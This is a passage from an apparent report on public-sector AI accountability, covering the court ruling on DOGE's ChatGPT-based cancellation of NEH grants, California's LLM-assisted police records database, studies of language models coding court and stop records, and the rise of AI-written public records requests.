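Her reasoning is persuasive. If the excuse worked, an agency could get away with discrimination by having a chatbot do the sorting. But this was an easy case, because Fox had defended the answers under oath. The ruling would be harder to apply to an agency that says its staff check every answer, as the VA does. McMahon holds the government responsible for classifications it adopts, so a challenger would have to show that the checking was a formality. The best evidence would be the share of the chatbot's recommendations that staff had rejected, as it would be for the Home Office's IPIC tool.

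In *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), the law firm Feldesman calls the ruling an important precedent. This slightly overstates the ruling's weight, since a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. The result also didn't depend on ChatGPT. DOGE would have had no authority over the grants even if it had chosen them by hand, and Fox's keyword search singled out minorities before he asked the chatbot anything.

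### What grantees and the agency had lost

McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. According to Feldesman, the order reinstates the grants and stops the government from spending the money on anything else. An interim order in 2025 had already frozen the money, so it was still available to pay out. But of the five individual grantees in the lawsuit whose grants had fixed end dates, four had passed those dates before the ruling, one of them by a week.

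Several had arranged their working lives around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job. She lost her $60,000 grant before it began. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian, said his grant had barred him from teaching, so he had no other income when DOGE ended it partway through. William Goldstein had received $50,000 of his $60,000 for a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer. Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at a historical society because it depended on $30,000 from NEH.

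NEH lost control of its own grants. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about 20 years, could recall only a couple of earlier cancellations, both for breaking a grant's terms. The agency's chief information officer told one grantee that staff "didn't realize it was happening". NEH also lost staff and programmes in 2025, but McMahon had already dismissed the claims about those cuts that year, so her ruling doesn't restore the lost staff or programmes. ACLS is appealing the dismissal, and the appeals court scheduled a hearing for 29 May 2026.

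The ruling on the grants is also on appeal. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, is considering whether the cancellations violated the guarantee of equal treatment, according to Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. Even if the grantees win there, they may have trouble getting paid. McMahon set the cancellations aside without ordering any payment, and acknowledged that grantees might have to seek the money in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. In August 2026 an appeals court blocked a separate mass freeze of Biden-era grants but said that agencies can't be forced to pay them out, according to Guillén's (2026) *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*.

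### Why a prompt is easier to audit

Anyone can read a prompt, whereas the Rotterdam reporters had to run many tests to learn whom the model penalised. Readers can see without statistics that Fox never defined DEI, and that Lavingia's script treated an internet connection as a luxury for a hospital system. A prompt also helps in court because it contains the official's criterion in plain English, as when Fox typed the viewpoint he was looking for.

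The test is also easy to repeat. Fox's question and the grant descriptions are public, so a historian could put them to ChatGPT again, then delete the words "Chinese American" from the description of the veterans' project and see whether the answer changes. This is the Rotterdam method, but it doesn't require a model file or anyone's personal data. An AI agent could run the test many times on every grant in a few hours.

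Lavingia's script could be tested in the same way, with a current model reading each contract in full. That would show how many of its mistakes came from the old model and the 10,000-character limit. Some would probably remain, because no model can tell from a contract alone whether the VA has the staff to take over the work.

### Why the results are harder to pin down

Rotterdam's model was a fixed file that always gave the same person the same score, whereas ChatGPT's owner regularly replaces the model behind it. McMahon's account of Fox's method doesn't name the model Fox used. If a newer model classifies the Albany house as unrelated to DEI, that doesn't prove the 2025 answer was unusual for its time.

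Answers can also vary between runs of the same model. Suppose ChatGPT would answer yes to a borderline description 60% of the time. An official and an auditor who each ask once will get the same answer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so one mismatch means little. An auditor has to ask perhaps 50 times and report the share of yeses. If that share is close to half, the decision on the grant depended largely on chance, which is itself a serious finding.

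An auditor would also need the prompt's exact wording, which is in some doubt. Techdirt quotes a longer version of Fox's prompt, which also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Yet the recorded answer on the plastics study begins with "This description", and the one on the West Texas veterans with "This initiative". The plastics answer is also about 180 characters long, over the limit of 120. Either ChatGPT did not follow its instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. An auditor would also need to know whether he asked about each grant in a new chat, because earlier questions in the same chat can influence later answers. McMahon's theory that ChatGPT learned what DOGE wanted from DOGE's repeated requests depends on this.

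ChatGPT's explanations are the least reliable part of the record. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and Fox had told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no. Unless the model worked through the question first, as many newer ones do, it wrote the yes or no before any reasons, so the explanation could justify the answer but couldn't have led to it. The spreadsheets are therefore strong evidence of the reasons DOGE was willing to accept, but they can't establish why ChatGPT labelled a particular grant as DEI.

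Much of this would be easy to fix if agencies kept a record of the model's exact version, its settings, the full prompt and every answer, including any that officials discarded. The NEH lawsuits turned up some of these records, but only after the government had claimed there were only 27 documents.

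## Language models that read California's police files

Journalists and researchers in California have used language models to sort police files. They checked the models' work against the documents, unlike DOGE's staff, who accepted a chatbot's one-line answers about grants without reading the applications. The California database, the Police Records Access Project, opened to the public in August 2025 with about 1.5 million pages on some 12,000 cases of shootings, serious uses of force and misconduct.

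The tool that reads California's police files is probably the best-documented AI tool civil society has built. It audits what police officers did and which records their agencies released, not a government algorithm. But the same methods would work on rejection letters, appeal rulings or arrest reports, which are often all outsiders have when an agency withholds its model.

### Getting the records

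California kept most police discipline files secret until the Right to Know Act of 2018. The act opened files on shootings, force that killed or badly injured someone, and some kinds of misconduct. A 2021 law added more kinds of misconduct. A misconduct file becomes public only if the agency itself concluded that the officer broke the rules, or if the officer left before the investigation ended.

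Dozens of journalists filed hundreds of requests just after midnight on 1 January 2019, when the act took effect, according to Current's *How AI-assisted workflows are unlocking California police records*, an article by managers at KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The group grew to 40 newsrooms, and universities, defence lawyers and civil rights groups joined them. They have made more than 3,500 requests, according to Stanford's *New database makes once-secret police records accessible to the public*, and they ask nearly 700 agencies for records every year.

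Shah recounts in *Building Tools for Police Accountability* that some agencies began shredding files before the law took effect. Others claimed that injuries weren't serious enough to count under the law. Richmond police withheld records of 73 dog bites until the news organisations sued and won. The coalition has filed dozens of such lawsuits.

### From loose files to cases

The records arrive on paper, on hard drives and, in one case, on a CD with a staple through it. A single death can produce reports from several officers, a coroner and a district attorney, and different agencies may send them years apart. Lisa Pickoff-White, the project's director of research, compared the work to doing 1,000 puzzles at once.

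Software first turns the scanned pages into text. A language model then extracts the incident date and case type from each file, a step called structured extraction. Dates are hard for ordinary software because one agency writes "February 4, 2025", another stamps "02042025" on every page, and another leaves a handwritten note at the bottom. The same technique can find officers' names, places, weapons and reasons for a stop, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), from the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group. When the database opened, the project was using two of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, according to Current's *California news coalition launches database of police misconduct records*.

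The extracted facts help staff decide which files belong to the same case. HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible* reports that people continuously supervised this grouping, though HRDAG's newsletter gives the impression that the models did it. After the files are grouped, the model extracts the facts again from the whole case, so it can use a date from the coroner's report that is missing from a police report.

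Officers list their standard gear in nearly every report, so a search for "pepper spray" would bring up many cases in which nobody used it. The project therefore has a model summarise each case and ranks the results by the summaries. The site returns only documents that contain the search term, so a model cannot invent a match.

Agencies are supposed to remove victims' private details before they release a file. Pickoff-White said that some agencies black out officers' names but leave in the phone numbers and home addresses of sexual assault victims. Models flag these details, along with medical information and Social Security numbers. The public site leaves out the files that contain them, so some cases show no files.

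Models help decide which files the site withholds and which results come first, so KQED's managers go too far when they write that "AI does not determine what the public sees". Their claim is true of how the site matches search terms.

### Checking the extraction by hand

To measure the models' accuracy, staff sampled cases from every year and every type of agency, read the files, recorded the correct dates and case types, and compared these with the models' answers. Where the models did badly, the team changed the extraction method and tested it again. They labelled more files by hand when necessary, because a method adjusted many times to suit one sample can score well on that sample and worse on other files.

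The team set a high bar for precision and accepted lower recall because they thought publishing a false statement about an officer was worse than leaving something out. People also read every case that the software classed as misconduct to confirm that the agency had found a violation. This keeps false accusations out of the misconduct category but doesn't recover the cases that the software missed. If it recognised 80 of 100 misconduct cases, staff would confirm those 80 and find the other 20 only if they were in a sample. The project's methodology page doesn't report precision or recall, so users can't estimate how many cases are missing from a category.

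### A small model for millions of pages

*Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) gives such figures for a later task. California agencies must send officers under investigation a written notice that shows when the case began and lists the original allegations. Andrews wanted to find the first page of every such notice in an archive of about 2.8 million pages. Having a large language model read every page would have cost too much, so Andrews used large models to train a small one.

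GPT-4o mini first labelled a selection of pages. People checked some of its labels and found 88% correct, 7% wrong and 5% unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that was given both the text and an image of each page, then reviewed the labels. Its judgments matched the human reviewers' on 91.5% of about 460 pages, though it labelled borderline pages as notices too often.

The small model learned from these labels, with human verdicts overriding the machines'. It fits in one megabyte and gives each page a score between 0 and 1, based on words and phrases such as "you are the subject". Andrews tested it on 462 pages that people had checked, after training it without them. Its users can choose the cut-off that suits them:

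| Cut-off | Recall | Precision | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 95% | 69% | A complete dataset that people will check later |
| 0.52 | 92% | 75% | A queue of pages for human reviewers |
| 0.63 | 81% | 88% | Sending pages to a language model that charges for each one |

The test pages contained a much larger share of notices than the archive does, so precision across the whole archive is probably lower than in the table. About 241,000 pages score between 0.1 and 0.9, the range Andrews thinks a person or a large model should check. Checking them at a minute a page would take one person about two years of full-time work.

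Andrews suggests automatically rejecting pages that score below 0.1, because no test page in that range was a notice. This is risky, as about 2.6 million pages score that low. If only 1 in 1,000 of them were a notice, the project would lose about 2,600 notices, more than the roughly 1,600 pages that score above 0.9. A test of 462 pages is too small to detect such a rate. Reading a random sample of several thousand low-scoring pages would show whether notices are that common among them.

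### Finding cases that agencies left out

The requesters also needed to know what agencies hadn't sent. California agencies report uses of force, deaths in custody and complaints against officers to the state Department of Justice, which publishes three databases. The project extracts the details of each case in its files and looks for the same incident in the state's data. When the state lists an incident that the project has no files on, staff go back to the agency and ask for them.

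KQED's managers write that this has identified thousands more cases that agencies might not otherwise have sent. The project's Online Journalism Awards entry, *Police Records Access Project*, claims that agencies would never have released them, which nobody can know. Neither account gives the number of these cases for which agencies then handed over files.

A gap doesn't prove that an agency hid something. The agency may still be investigating the incident and can then lawfully withhold the file. The model may also have misread a date, so that the project has the file but can't match it to the state's record. Still, this check gives requesters a list from another official source of what the agency ought to hold. People asking Britain's welfare ministry about its algorithms had no such list.

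### Estimating what neither list contains

Some incidents may be missing from both the files and the state's data. Statisticians can estimate how many from the overlap between the two lists, and HRDAG has used overlapping datasets to study unreported deaths involving police. In a hypothetical county, agencies have released files on 600 incidents, the state's data lists 500, and 400 appear in both.

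| | Files released | No files released |
|---|---|---|
| In the state's data | 400 | 100 |
| Not in the state's data | 200 | Unknown |

Among the incidents the state knows about, agencies released four for every one they didn't. If the same ratio holds among those the state doesn't know about, the 200 released incidents imply another 50 that are on neither list. The estimated total is 750, which also comes from a formula:

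total = (incidents with files × incidents in the state's data) / incidents on both lists = (600 × 500) / 400 = 750.

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful in California, where the same agencies supply both lists, and an agency that hides a beating from the state will probably hide it from journalists too. The coalition also cited incidents from the state's data in its requests, which made those incidents more likely to appear on both lists. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low, so 50 would be closer to a minimum. An analyst could reduce the problem by counting only files that agencies sent before anyone asked about particular incidents.

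Errors in matching have the opposite effect. If wrong dates hid 40 of the 400 matches, the estimated total would rise to 833, and the estimated number of incidents on neither list would nearly double, from 50 to 93. Checking the dates by hand therefore matters for this estimate as well as for the search page.

An analyst could use the same arithmetic to estimate roughly how many British government algorithms remain unknown, by comparing the Public Law Project's register of tools with the government's own. The analyst would have to leave out any tool the charity learned about from the government's list.

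### Errors and gaps that users found

Volunteers at Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public sources, tested the site for its guide to online research tools. Bellingcat's *Police Records Access Project* describes a case that the site dates to October 2023, although the document inside dates the incident to September 2014. Someone filtering by year would miss this case or count it in the wrong decade. One example doesn't establish how common such errors are, and the project tells users to check the original documents. A current model would probably get many of these dates right, since the two that the project used at launch are much weaker.

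The search also misses documents that use other words for the same thing. Searching for "Taser" won't find a report that only mentions an "electronic control weapon". A language model could search by meaning instead, but that would make it harder to guarantee that every result mentions what the user asked for.

In May 2026, The Center Square's *California spent millions on a police transparency website* reported a bigger gap. The newest case on the site was from September 2024, and the newest misconduct case was from January 2024. Bellingcat's guide states that the database updates every 24 hours, but Pickoff-White said that the team had updated it "at least once" since the launch and had only recently started to request records for 2025. She blamed agencies that refuse to cooperate, a problem that faster reading by AI doesn't solve, and said that her team didn't have the resources to fight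 them all.

### What people have done with the files

According to the project, people have searched the database more than 8 million times, and reporters have used the files for more than 100 stories. One investigation exposed agreements that let officers leave with a clean record despite misconduct. A public defender found that a sheriff's deputy had taken part in an earlier beating that led to a large settlement. An officer's name in the database does not by itself prove misconduct, because the files also include witnesses and officers who did nothing wrong.

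CalMatters (2026) investigated officers who had used slurs or made other openly biased remarks. Reporters searched the files and the AI-written case summaries for slurs and words such as "racist", and three journalists then read the cases and decided which ones met a definition they had developed with experts. They identified 148 such officers from 2014 to 2024. About 12% had lost their jobs over their remarks, 39% had been demoted or suspended or had their pay cut, and about 20% had received a reprimand or training. One officer had threatened transgender people on TikTok. His department let him resign, and in June 2026 he was working for another department.

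AI summaries helped the reporters find cases, but the law still limited what they could look at. The public filed more than 19,600 complaints of prejudice against California officers between 2016 and 2024, and agencies upheld 349 of them, under 2%. Most files on the rest are still secret, so no one can use the 148 officers to estimate how many biased officers the state has or how agencies treat complaints they reject.

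### The Siskiyou County videos

The public database doesn't yet include video or audio, but HRDAG helped lawyers search thousands of body-camera videos in a lawsuit against Siskiyou County, in the far north of California. Four Asian American residents, represented by the Asian Law Caucus and the ACLU of Northern California, filed the class action in 2022, alleging that the sheriff's deputies targeted their community.

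The lawyers' analysis of traffic stops found that 28% of the drivers deputies stopped in 2021 were Asian American, in a county where about 2% of adults are Asian. Deputies were also 19 times more likely to search Asian American drivers than white drivers during a stop. People from elsewhere also use the county's roads, so residents are an imperfect comparison for drivers, but through traffic could hardly account for a fourteenfold difference.

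In 2025 the ACLU received about 6,500 videos of traffic stops through discovery, more than its staff could process. Tarak Shah, an HRDAG data scientist who also managed the police records project, used software to transcribe the recordings so that the lawyers could search them as text, and helped them find stops to examine. In December 2025 the parties reached a partial settlement that restricts when deputies may stop vehicles. The court is to appoint a monitor to check that they comply.

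Despite its title, HRDAG's *How Processing Body-Worn Camera Footage Led to Reform on Traffic Stops* doesn't explain how much the videos contributed to the settlement, and its strongest figures came from the stop records. Transcripts also contain only what people said, and they may be least accurate for drivers who needed an interpreter.

The ACLU now wants to use the footage for its own monitoring, alongside the court's. HRDAG and students at the University of San Francisco are building models to measure how long each stop lasted and check whether the deputy turned the camera on at the start, gave the reason for the stop and offered an interpreter. Comparing a video with the officer's written report would be harder but more valuable, since it could help expose false reports like the one in Oregon.

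### Early tests on court records

Language models were much worse at this kind of work a few years ago. Shastri, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo two sets of court records that people had already coded by hand. One came from journalists at American Public Media, where a team of seven had spent a year documenting how prosecutors in part of Mississippi chose juries and found that they rejected Black jurors at 4.5 times the rate of white ones. The other came from researchers who had scanned and read eviction files in Massachusetts.

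| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zip code of the property in an eviction | 95.8% |
| How the eviction case ended | 94.9% |
| Names of the jurors chosen | 81.6% |
| Whether the landlord had a lawyer | 71.0% |
| Whether a lawyer had alleged discrimination in choosing the jury | 23.2% |
| Number of men and women on the jury | 3.6% |

Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy on the question about alleged discrimination to 76.8%. Counting men and women remained difficult because the model had to read up to 400 pages of transcript and not be misled when a prosecutor misread a name and corrected it. An older model reached 34% accuracy when it was given only the final roll call and had been trained on similar ones.

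Shastri and colleagues also tested whether these errors would change an audit's conclusions, which fewer studies do, and found that they would. The true ratio of women to men on the juries was 1.36, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers gave 1.22. When the researchers ranked ten prosecutors by how far their juries favoured women, the model's answers put nine in the wrong place. Errors that change the overall ratio only modestly could therefore lead a journalist to accuse the wrong person.

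Current models are far better at reading long documents, and an auditor today would have the model list the jurors and would use ordinary code to count them. Models can also look at the page itself, as Claude did for Andrews, which helps with the handwritten notes that caused many of the mistakes in the eviction files. Testing whether errors change the ranking is still worthwhile for any new model.

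### Judging a million police stops

Deciding whether the police broke the law is a harder task for a model. American officers may stop a pedestrian only if specific facts give them reason to suspect a crime. In a large city that the researchers don't name, officers type a short justification for every stop. After a lawsuit, civil rights lawyers got the right to review random samples. They judged 41,332 stops made between 2012 and 2023, about 4% of the total, and found 80.3% lawful. In one justification they rejected, the officer's only reason was that a man was "acting suspiciously" in front of a high school.

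Abrams and Choi, in *Prose and Cons*, used these judgments for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing language model extra training on examples of one task. They then compared several judges with the lawyers:

| Who or what judged the stops | Agreement with the civil rights lawyers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model, fine-tuned | 87.9% |
| The city's own lawyer, on 1,311 stops | 87.0% |
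| GPT-5.2, with detailed instructions only | 81.5% |
| Calling every stop lawful | 80.3% |
| A law student with training | 77.0% |

The fifth row is the baseline for the others. GPT-5.2 was a stronger model than GPT-4.1, but without examples from the city it barely did better than approving everything. The best model scored 90.1% overall but did worse on unlawful stops. The paper's accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) imply that the model found roughly 70% of the stops the lawyers thought unlawful, and that about three in four of its "unlawful" labels were right.

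On the 85% of stops where the model was most confident, though, it agreed with the lawyers 95% of the time. Where it was least confident, the two sides' lawyers often disagreed with each other too. People could read only the uncertain 15%, but that would still be about 150,000 stops.

Abrams and Choi applied the model to all 1,010,099 stops. After controlling for time, place and officer, they found that stops of Black men were 1.6 percentage points more likely to be unlawful than stops of white men. This gap is much smaller than the model's 10% error rate, so it is reliable only if the errors fall evenly on both groups. In their simulation, replacing the half of officers most likely to make unlawful stops with average ones reduced unlawful stops by only 12.7%. If that is right, the city would gain more from changing how it trains and supervises all officers than from removing a few.

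The model assesses only what an officer wrote. An officer who learns which phrases the model accepts can write them after an unlawful stop, as Houston-area police learned to type vague reasons into the plate-reader system. A city that used the model to discipline officers would give them a strong reason to do this. Currently, officers who fail to justify a stop mostly get a verbal warning.

### Money, staff and work by hand

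California gave the University of California, Berkeley $6.87 million over three years, starting in 2023, to build the Police Records Access Project. That is about $570 for each of the 12,000 cases published, but the money also paid for records requests, training for journalists and some reporting. Roc Nation, an entertainment company, and the Sony Foundation had funded earlier work, and Google's journalism programme helped with the public site. Microsoft donated computing, according to HRDAG's *Millions of Pages of Police Use-of-Force Files Available through New Searchable Database*. Shah said there that accountability groups need such corporate donations because they don't have enough computing power of their own.

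People still did much of the work. A full-time requests manager files requests for reporters and follows up on them every year, and in busy periods the coalition sent hundreds of emails a week. Staff supervised the grouping of files, labelled the samples and read every suspected misconduct case. The project also paid $150,000 to a press freedom clinic at another campus, the University of California, Irvine, for legal help getting records. Language models made sorting the archive affordable, but people obtained most of the files the models processed by requesting them repeatedly or suing.

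The state grant ended in June 2026, and California didn't renew it. According to The College Fix's *California stops funding UC Berkeley's police transparency website* (2026), the university says it needs more money, while Governor Gavin Newsom's administration says more money wasn't part of the agreement. HRDAG has its own foundation grants and has kept working on the files. The team is preparing to release its tools as open-source software so that groups in other states can use them.

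Chris Burbank, a former police chief, told The Center Square that the state should make departments publish the files themselves. Pickoff-White agreed that this would be easier and cheaper, but she worried that departments might not publish everything. Someone would still have to compare what they published with the state's data.

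## AI-written records requests and the new limits on them

The newsrooms behind California's police archive sent more than 3,500 records requests to build it, and most of the other investigations also began with a request. A chatbot can now write one in seconds. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that public bodies complain they can't keep up and that some American states have made requests easier to refuse.

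### How much of the growth comes from AI

Americans request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) gives the totals for each fiscal year, which ends in September:

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Overdue requests at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928,353 | 5,268 | 206,720 |
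| 2023 | 1,199,699 | 4,944 | 200,843 |
| 2024 | 1,501,432 | 5,628 | 267,056 |
| 2025 | 1,707,197 | 4,823 | 339,671 |

David Cuillier, who studies open records at the University of Florida, estimated that AI wrote some or all of at least 29% of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026, up from almost none before 2025. If other agencies followed the same pattern, AI caused little of the 62% rise in requests between 2022 and 2024. The Justice Department's compliance chief called the 2024 jump "unprecedented" but couldn't comment on its causes, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

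The Department of Education may not be typical, since it isn't among the five departments that receive 84% of federal requests. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) alone receives 60%, including requests from people who want their own immigration files, and it accounted for about half of the increase in 2025. The 29% also doesn't measure how much AI increased the number of requests, since some of the people it counts would have sent one without AI.

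Newsroom America doesn't explain how Cuillier recognised the AI-written requests, and any such figure depends on the method. The blogger foimonkey describes one method in *The impact of AI on UK FOI requests*. Foimonkey trained a small language model on about 38,000 requests from the early years of the British request website WhatDoTheyKnow and about 13,000 that foimonkey had generated, mostly with GPT-4o. The model then classified more than a million real requests. Over 770,000 of them dated from before ChatGPT, so people must have written them, and the model labelled 99.9% of these correctly. The share it attributes to AI has risen steeply since early 2023.

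In that test, the detector rarely mistook the older human writing for AI. The test can't measure how many AI-written requests the detector misses, because nobody knows which recent ones AI wrote, and foimonkey wasn't sure the detector would catch text from Claude or Gemini. Recent requests that it classed as human average 160 words, against 135 before ChatGPT, so it may be missing AI-written requests that people edited. People may also have picked up the style from the AI-written requests they can read on the site.

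Records staff gave lower estimates of the share of requests written with AI. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 current and recent federal staff, conducted between January and March 2026. It found that 46% had received requests they thought AI had generated, 4% had not, and 50% didn't know. Among those who had, 58% thought such requests made up 10% or less of the total, and 16% thought they made up more than a quarter. An earlier British survey, reported in *A Request Too Far* (Cuillier, Kimball and colleagues, 2025), found 26 records officers who had seen such requests, 31 who had not and 17 who were unsure. Most of those who estimated a share put it between 0.1% and 5%.

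Staff are guessing that AI wrote these requests, though. They mentioned stiff language, repeated errors and requests arriving seconds apart. The timing suggests a script more than a chatbot, and scripts and letter templates existed long before language models.

The growth in appeals may owe more to AI. Federal appeals against refusals rose by 59% in 2025, from 20,115 to 32,059, while requests rose by 14%. Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records expects about 6,000 appeals in 2026, twice as many as in 2021. An appeal requires a legal argument, which a chatbot can write for someone who couldn't. But appeals would likely also rise if overworked staff were handling requests badly, and neither set of figures separates the two causes.

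### Firms that send requests in bulk

The heaviest users of state and local records laws include companies that resell what they get. Panton, a Vermont town of 660 people, used to receive about one request a year from the company SmartProcure. SmartProcure began sending them quarterly, and other companies then began sending more specific requests at least monthly. Kyle Rowe, the town clerk, compared answering them to doing unpaid opposition research on taxpayers' time.

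These companies collect records from thousands of agencies and use AI to turn them into sales leads for businesses that want government customers. Investors have put $52 million into Starbridge and $25.5 million into Pursuit. SmartProcure and Pursuit each send roughly 180,000 records requests a year, which means each sends about as many in a week as the California police records coalition has sent since 2019.

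NationGraph, another of these firms, claims about 10,000 requests a day. That would be 3.65 million a year, more than twice the federal total and about 40 for each of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States. Panton's experience suggests that small towns receive far fewer, so either the firm concentrates on larger agencies or its claim is too high.

Some political groups also send requests in bulk. CJR's *Too many FOIA requests, too little transparency* describes Metric Media as an organisation that uses records laws as a political tool. In the federal survey, one respondent complained that people linked to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, sent large requests for emails.

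Individuals and reporters each send far fewer requests than the companies do. Currie and Spring found 51 requests about the British welfare ministry's algorithms in almost seven years. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many people are asking, and a limit on how many each requester can send would affect the companies most.

### What AI does well and badly in a request

Ordinary people rarely use records laws. In *Building Stronger Communities Through Accessible Public Records* (Pemberton, 2026), an interview published by the legal software company Everlaw, Cuillier says that requesters are mostly lawyers, journalists and people with money. The process is legalistic and takes time to complete.

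A chatbot can help with both problems. It can suggest which office probably holds a record, phrase the question to fit the law, track the deadline and draft the reminder. This help is probably most useful for appeals, since some requesters got documents from Britain's welfare ministry only by complaining to the regulator. Whether AI-written requests succeed more often than others is an open question, according to foimonkey.

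The most common fault in AI-written requests is asking for too much. The requests that foimonkey's detector attributed to AI average 249 words. Since ChatGPT appeared, phrases such as "all documents" have roughly doubled in frequency on WhatDoTheyKnow. Requests for five years of data have also roughly doubled, while foimonkey would expect a person to ask for one to three years.

A chatbot that broadens a records request can leave the requester with nothing. A British council may refuse a request that would take more than 18 hours to answer. If finding the records for each year takes five hours, a request for three years needs 15 hours of staff time and should get an answer. If a chatbot expands that request to five years, it needs 25 hours, and the council can refuse all of it, although it must help the requester narrow it.

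Chatbots also get the law wrong, and British records officers have seen requests that cite court cases and regulators' decisions that don't exist. Some requests to Scottish bodies cite the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which doesn't apply to them. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* warns that the commissioner, who decides appeals in Scotland, is unlikely to support unchecked AI-generated appeals and may refuse to investigate them as frivolous or vexatious. It advises people to write the first draft themselves and then ask the AI tool for suggestions, which keeps the request to what they wanted to know. Asking the tool to shorten its own draft also helps.

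### Redaction by AI

Agencies are using AI to answer requests too. Almost 20% of the agencies that responded to a survey used AI or machine learning to process requests, according to a 2025 National Archives report cited in Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026). Many now want it to redact, or black out, the parts of documents that the law lets them withhold. Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, reports that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's and the Justice Department uses one from Veritone. The health department is building its own, called FRED. Employees still review what the tools recommend.

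Language models are well suited to part of redaction. About 61% of the exemptions that federal agencies cited in 2025 protected personal privacy, so much of the work is finding names, addresses and phone numbers. The California project already uses models to find such details in police files. Another 23% protected law enforcement techniques, which require an official to judge whether releasing a passage would do harm. The National Archives report warned that AI is "not a substitute for a FOIA professional's judgment" on such questions.

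Cuillier fears that redaction software could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy". He has a point. If the software leaves a victim's name in a file, the victim complains and the agency is embarrassed, but if it blacks out a harmless sentence, the requester can't tell that anything went wrong. An agency that adjusts the software in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it black out more, much as DOGE's engineer corrected his contract script only for the contracts it had failed to flag.

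An agency could check for this by running the software on files that experienced staff had already redacted and counting where it redacted more than they did and where it redacted less. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated records requests for journalists for over a decade, proposes similar testing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. He wants agencies to show that a tool leads to more or faster releases of information, and considers AI low-risk for tasks such as acknowledging requests and removing duplicate files. In 2024, a subcommittee he served on asked the Justice Department for guidance on using AI for FOIA, but the department hasn't issued any. The White House memo that sets rules for "high-impact" AI doesn't presume that FOIA processing is high-impact, though Marshall thinks it should.

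Outsiders will also want to audit the redaction software, but contractors may claim trade secrets, as they do with other government algorithms. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025) describes the researcher Capaldi's proposal to stop agencies from using the trade secrets exemption to hide how a contractor's AI handles requests.

### New rules in Britain, California, Indiana and Australia

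Britain has not changed its freedom of information law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, on 22 October 2026, after records staff told it that AI might explain the rise in requests in 2025. The guidance treats AI like any other technology that people use to write. A request isn't invalid just because a chatbot drafted it or because it contains mistakes, and staff may politely correct the mistakes.

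British agencies can still ask what an unclear request means, refuse one that would cost too much to answer, or refuse one as vexatious, for instance when someone uses AI to send repeated requests for nearly the same information. The ICO also offers them a website notice that asks people to check that an AI draft is short, accurate and limited to what they want.

Some American agencies now also use captchas, the puzzles that websites set to keep out automated visitors, on their request portals. Federal staff had asked for this in the survey, with good reason. One reported 100 requests within seconds, and another had received a request that consisted of the word "hello". A captcha should slow down a script without affecting a person who pastes in a chatbot's draft, so it is one of the less harmful limits.

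California passed two laws in 2026. The first, SB 1159, excludes AI systems and autonomous agents from terms such as "person" and "member of the public". GovBuddy's *SB 1159* lists the affected laws, which include the Public Records Act, the acts on open meetings and the state's main environmental review law. The Assembly passed the bill 74–0 and the Senate approved the final version 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

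The law concerns who makes a request, not how they wrote it, so someone who drafts one with ChatGPT and sends it in their own name should keep the same rights. It is less clear when an AI agent sends requests on a person's instructions, because the person could argue that the requests are theirs and an agency could argue that the agent made them. The law also doesn't limit firms that file requests in bulk, such as SmartProcure, because California's records law counts companies as persons.

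The second law, AB 1821, gives California agencies 10 business days to tell a requester whether they will release records, and up to 14 more in unusual circumstances, according to CalMatters' *AB 1821* (2026). The old limits were 10 and 14 calendar days, so the longest lawful wait for a first answer rises from 24 calendar days to about 34. Agencies can take longer to release the records themselves.

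An earlier version of AB 1821 went much further. The First Amendment Coalition's *FAC opposes AB 1821* (2026) called the 10 June text "a major attack on transparency", and the bill's author removed the most damaging parts on 25 June. Lassen News' *California lawmaker rolls back new public records barriers after fierce opposition* reports that the coalition and the state's ACLU then became neutral, while dozens of other groups stayed opposed. One of those groups objected that the change "would normalize delay" for communities that need information quickly.

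Indiana's stricter law lets agencies charge requesters from other states, answer residents first and deny requests they suspect are attempts to scrape data. Adams County, Indiana, has also banned commercial use of its records. In September 2025, the Australian government introduced a bill proposing application fees for records requests, except when people ask for information about themselves. It gave AI-generated requests as one reason for the fees.

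### How overwhelmed agencies are

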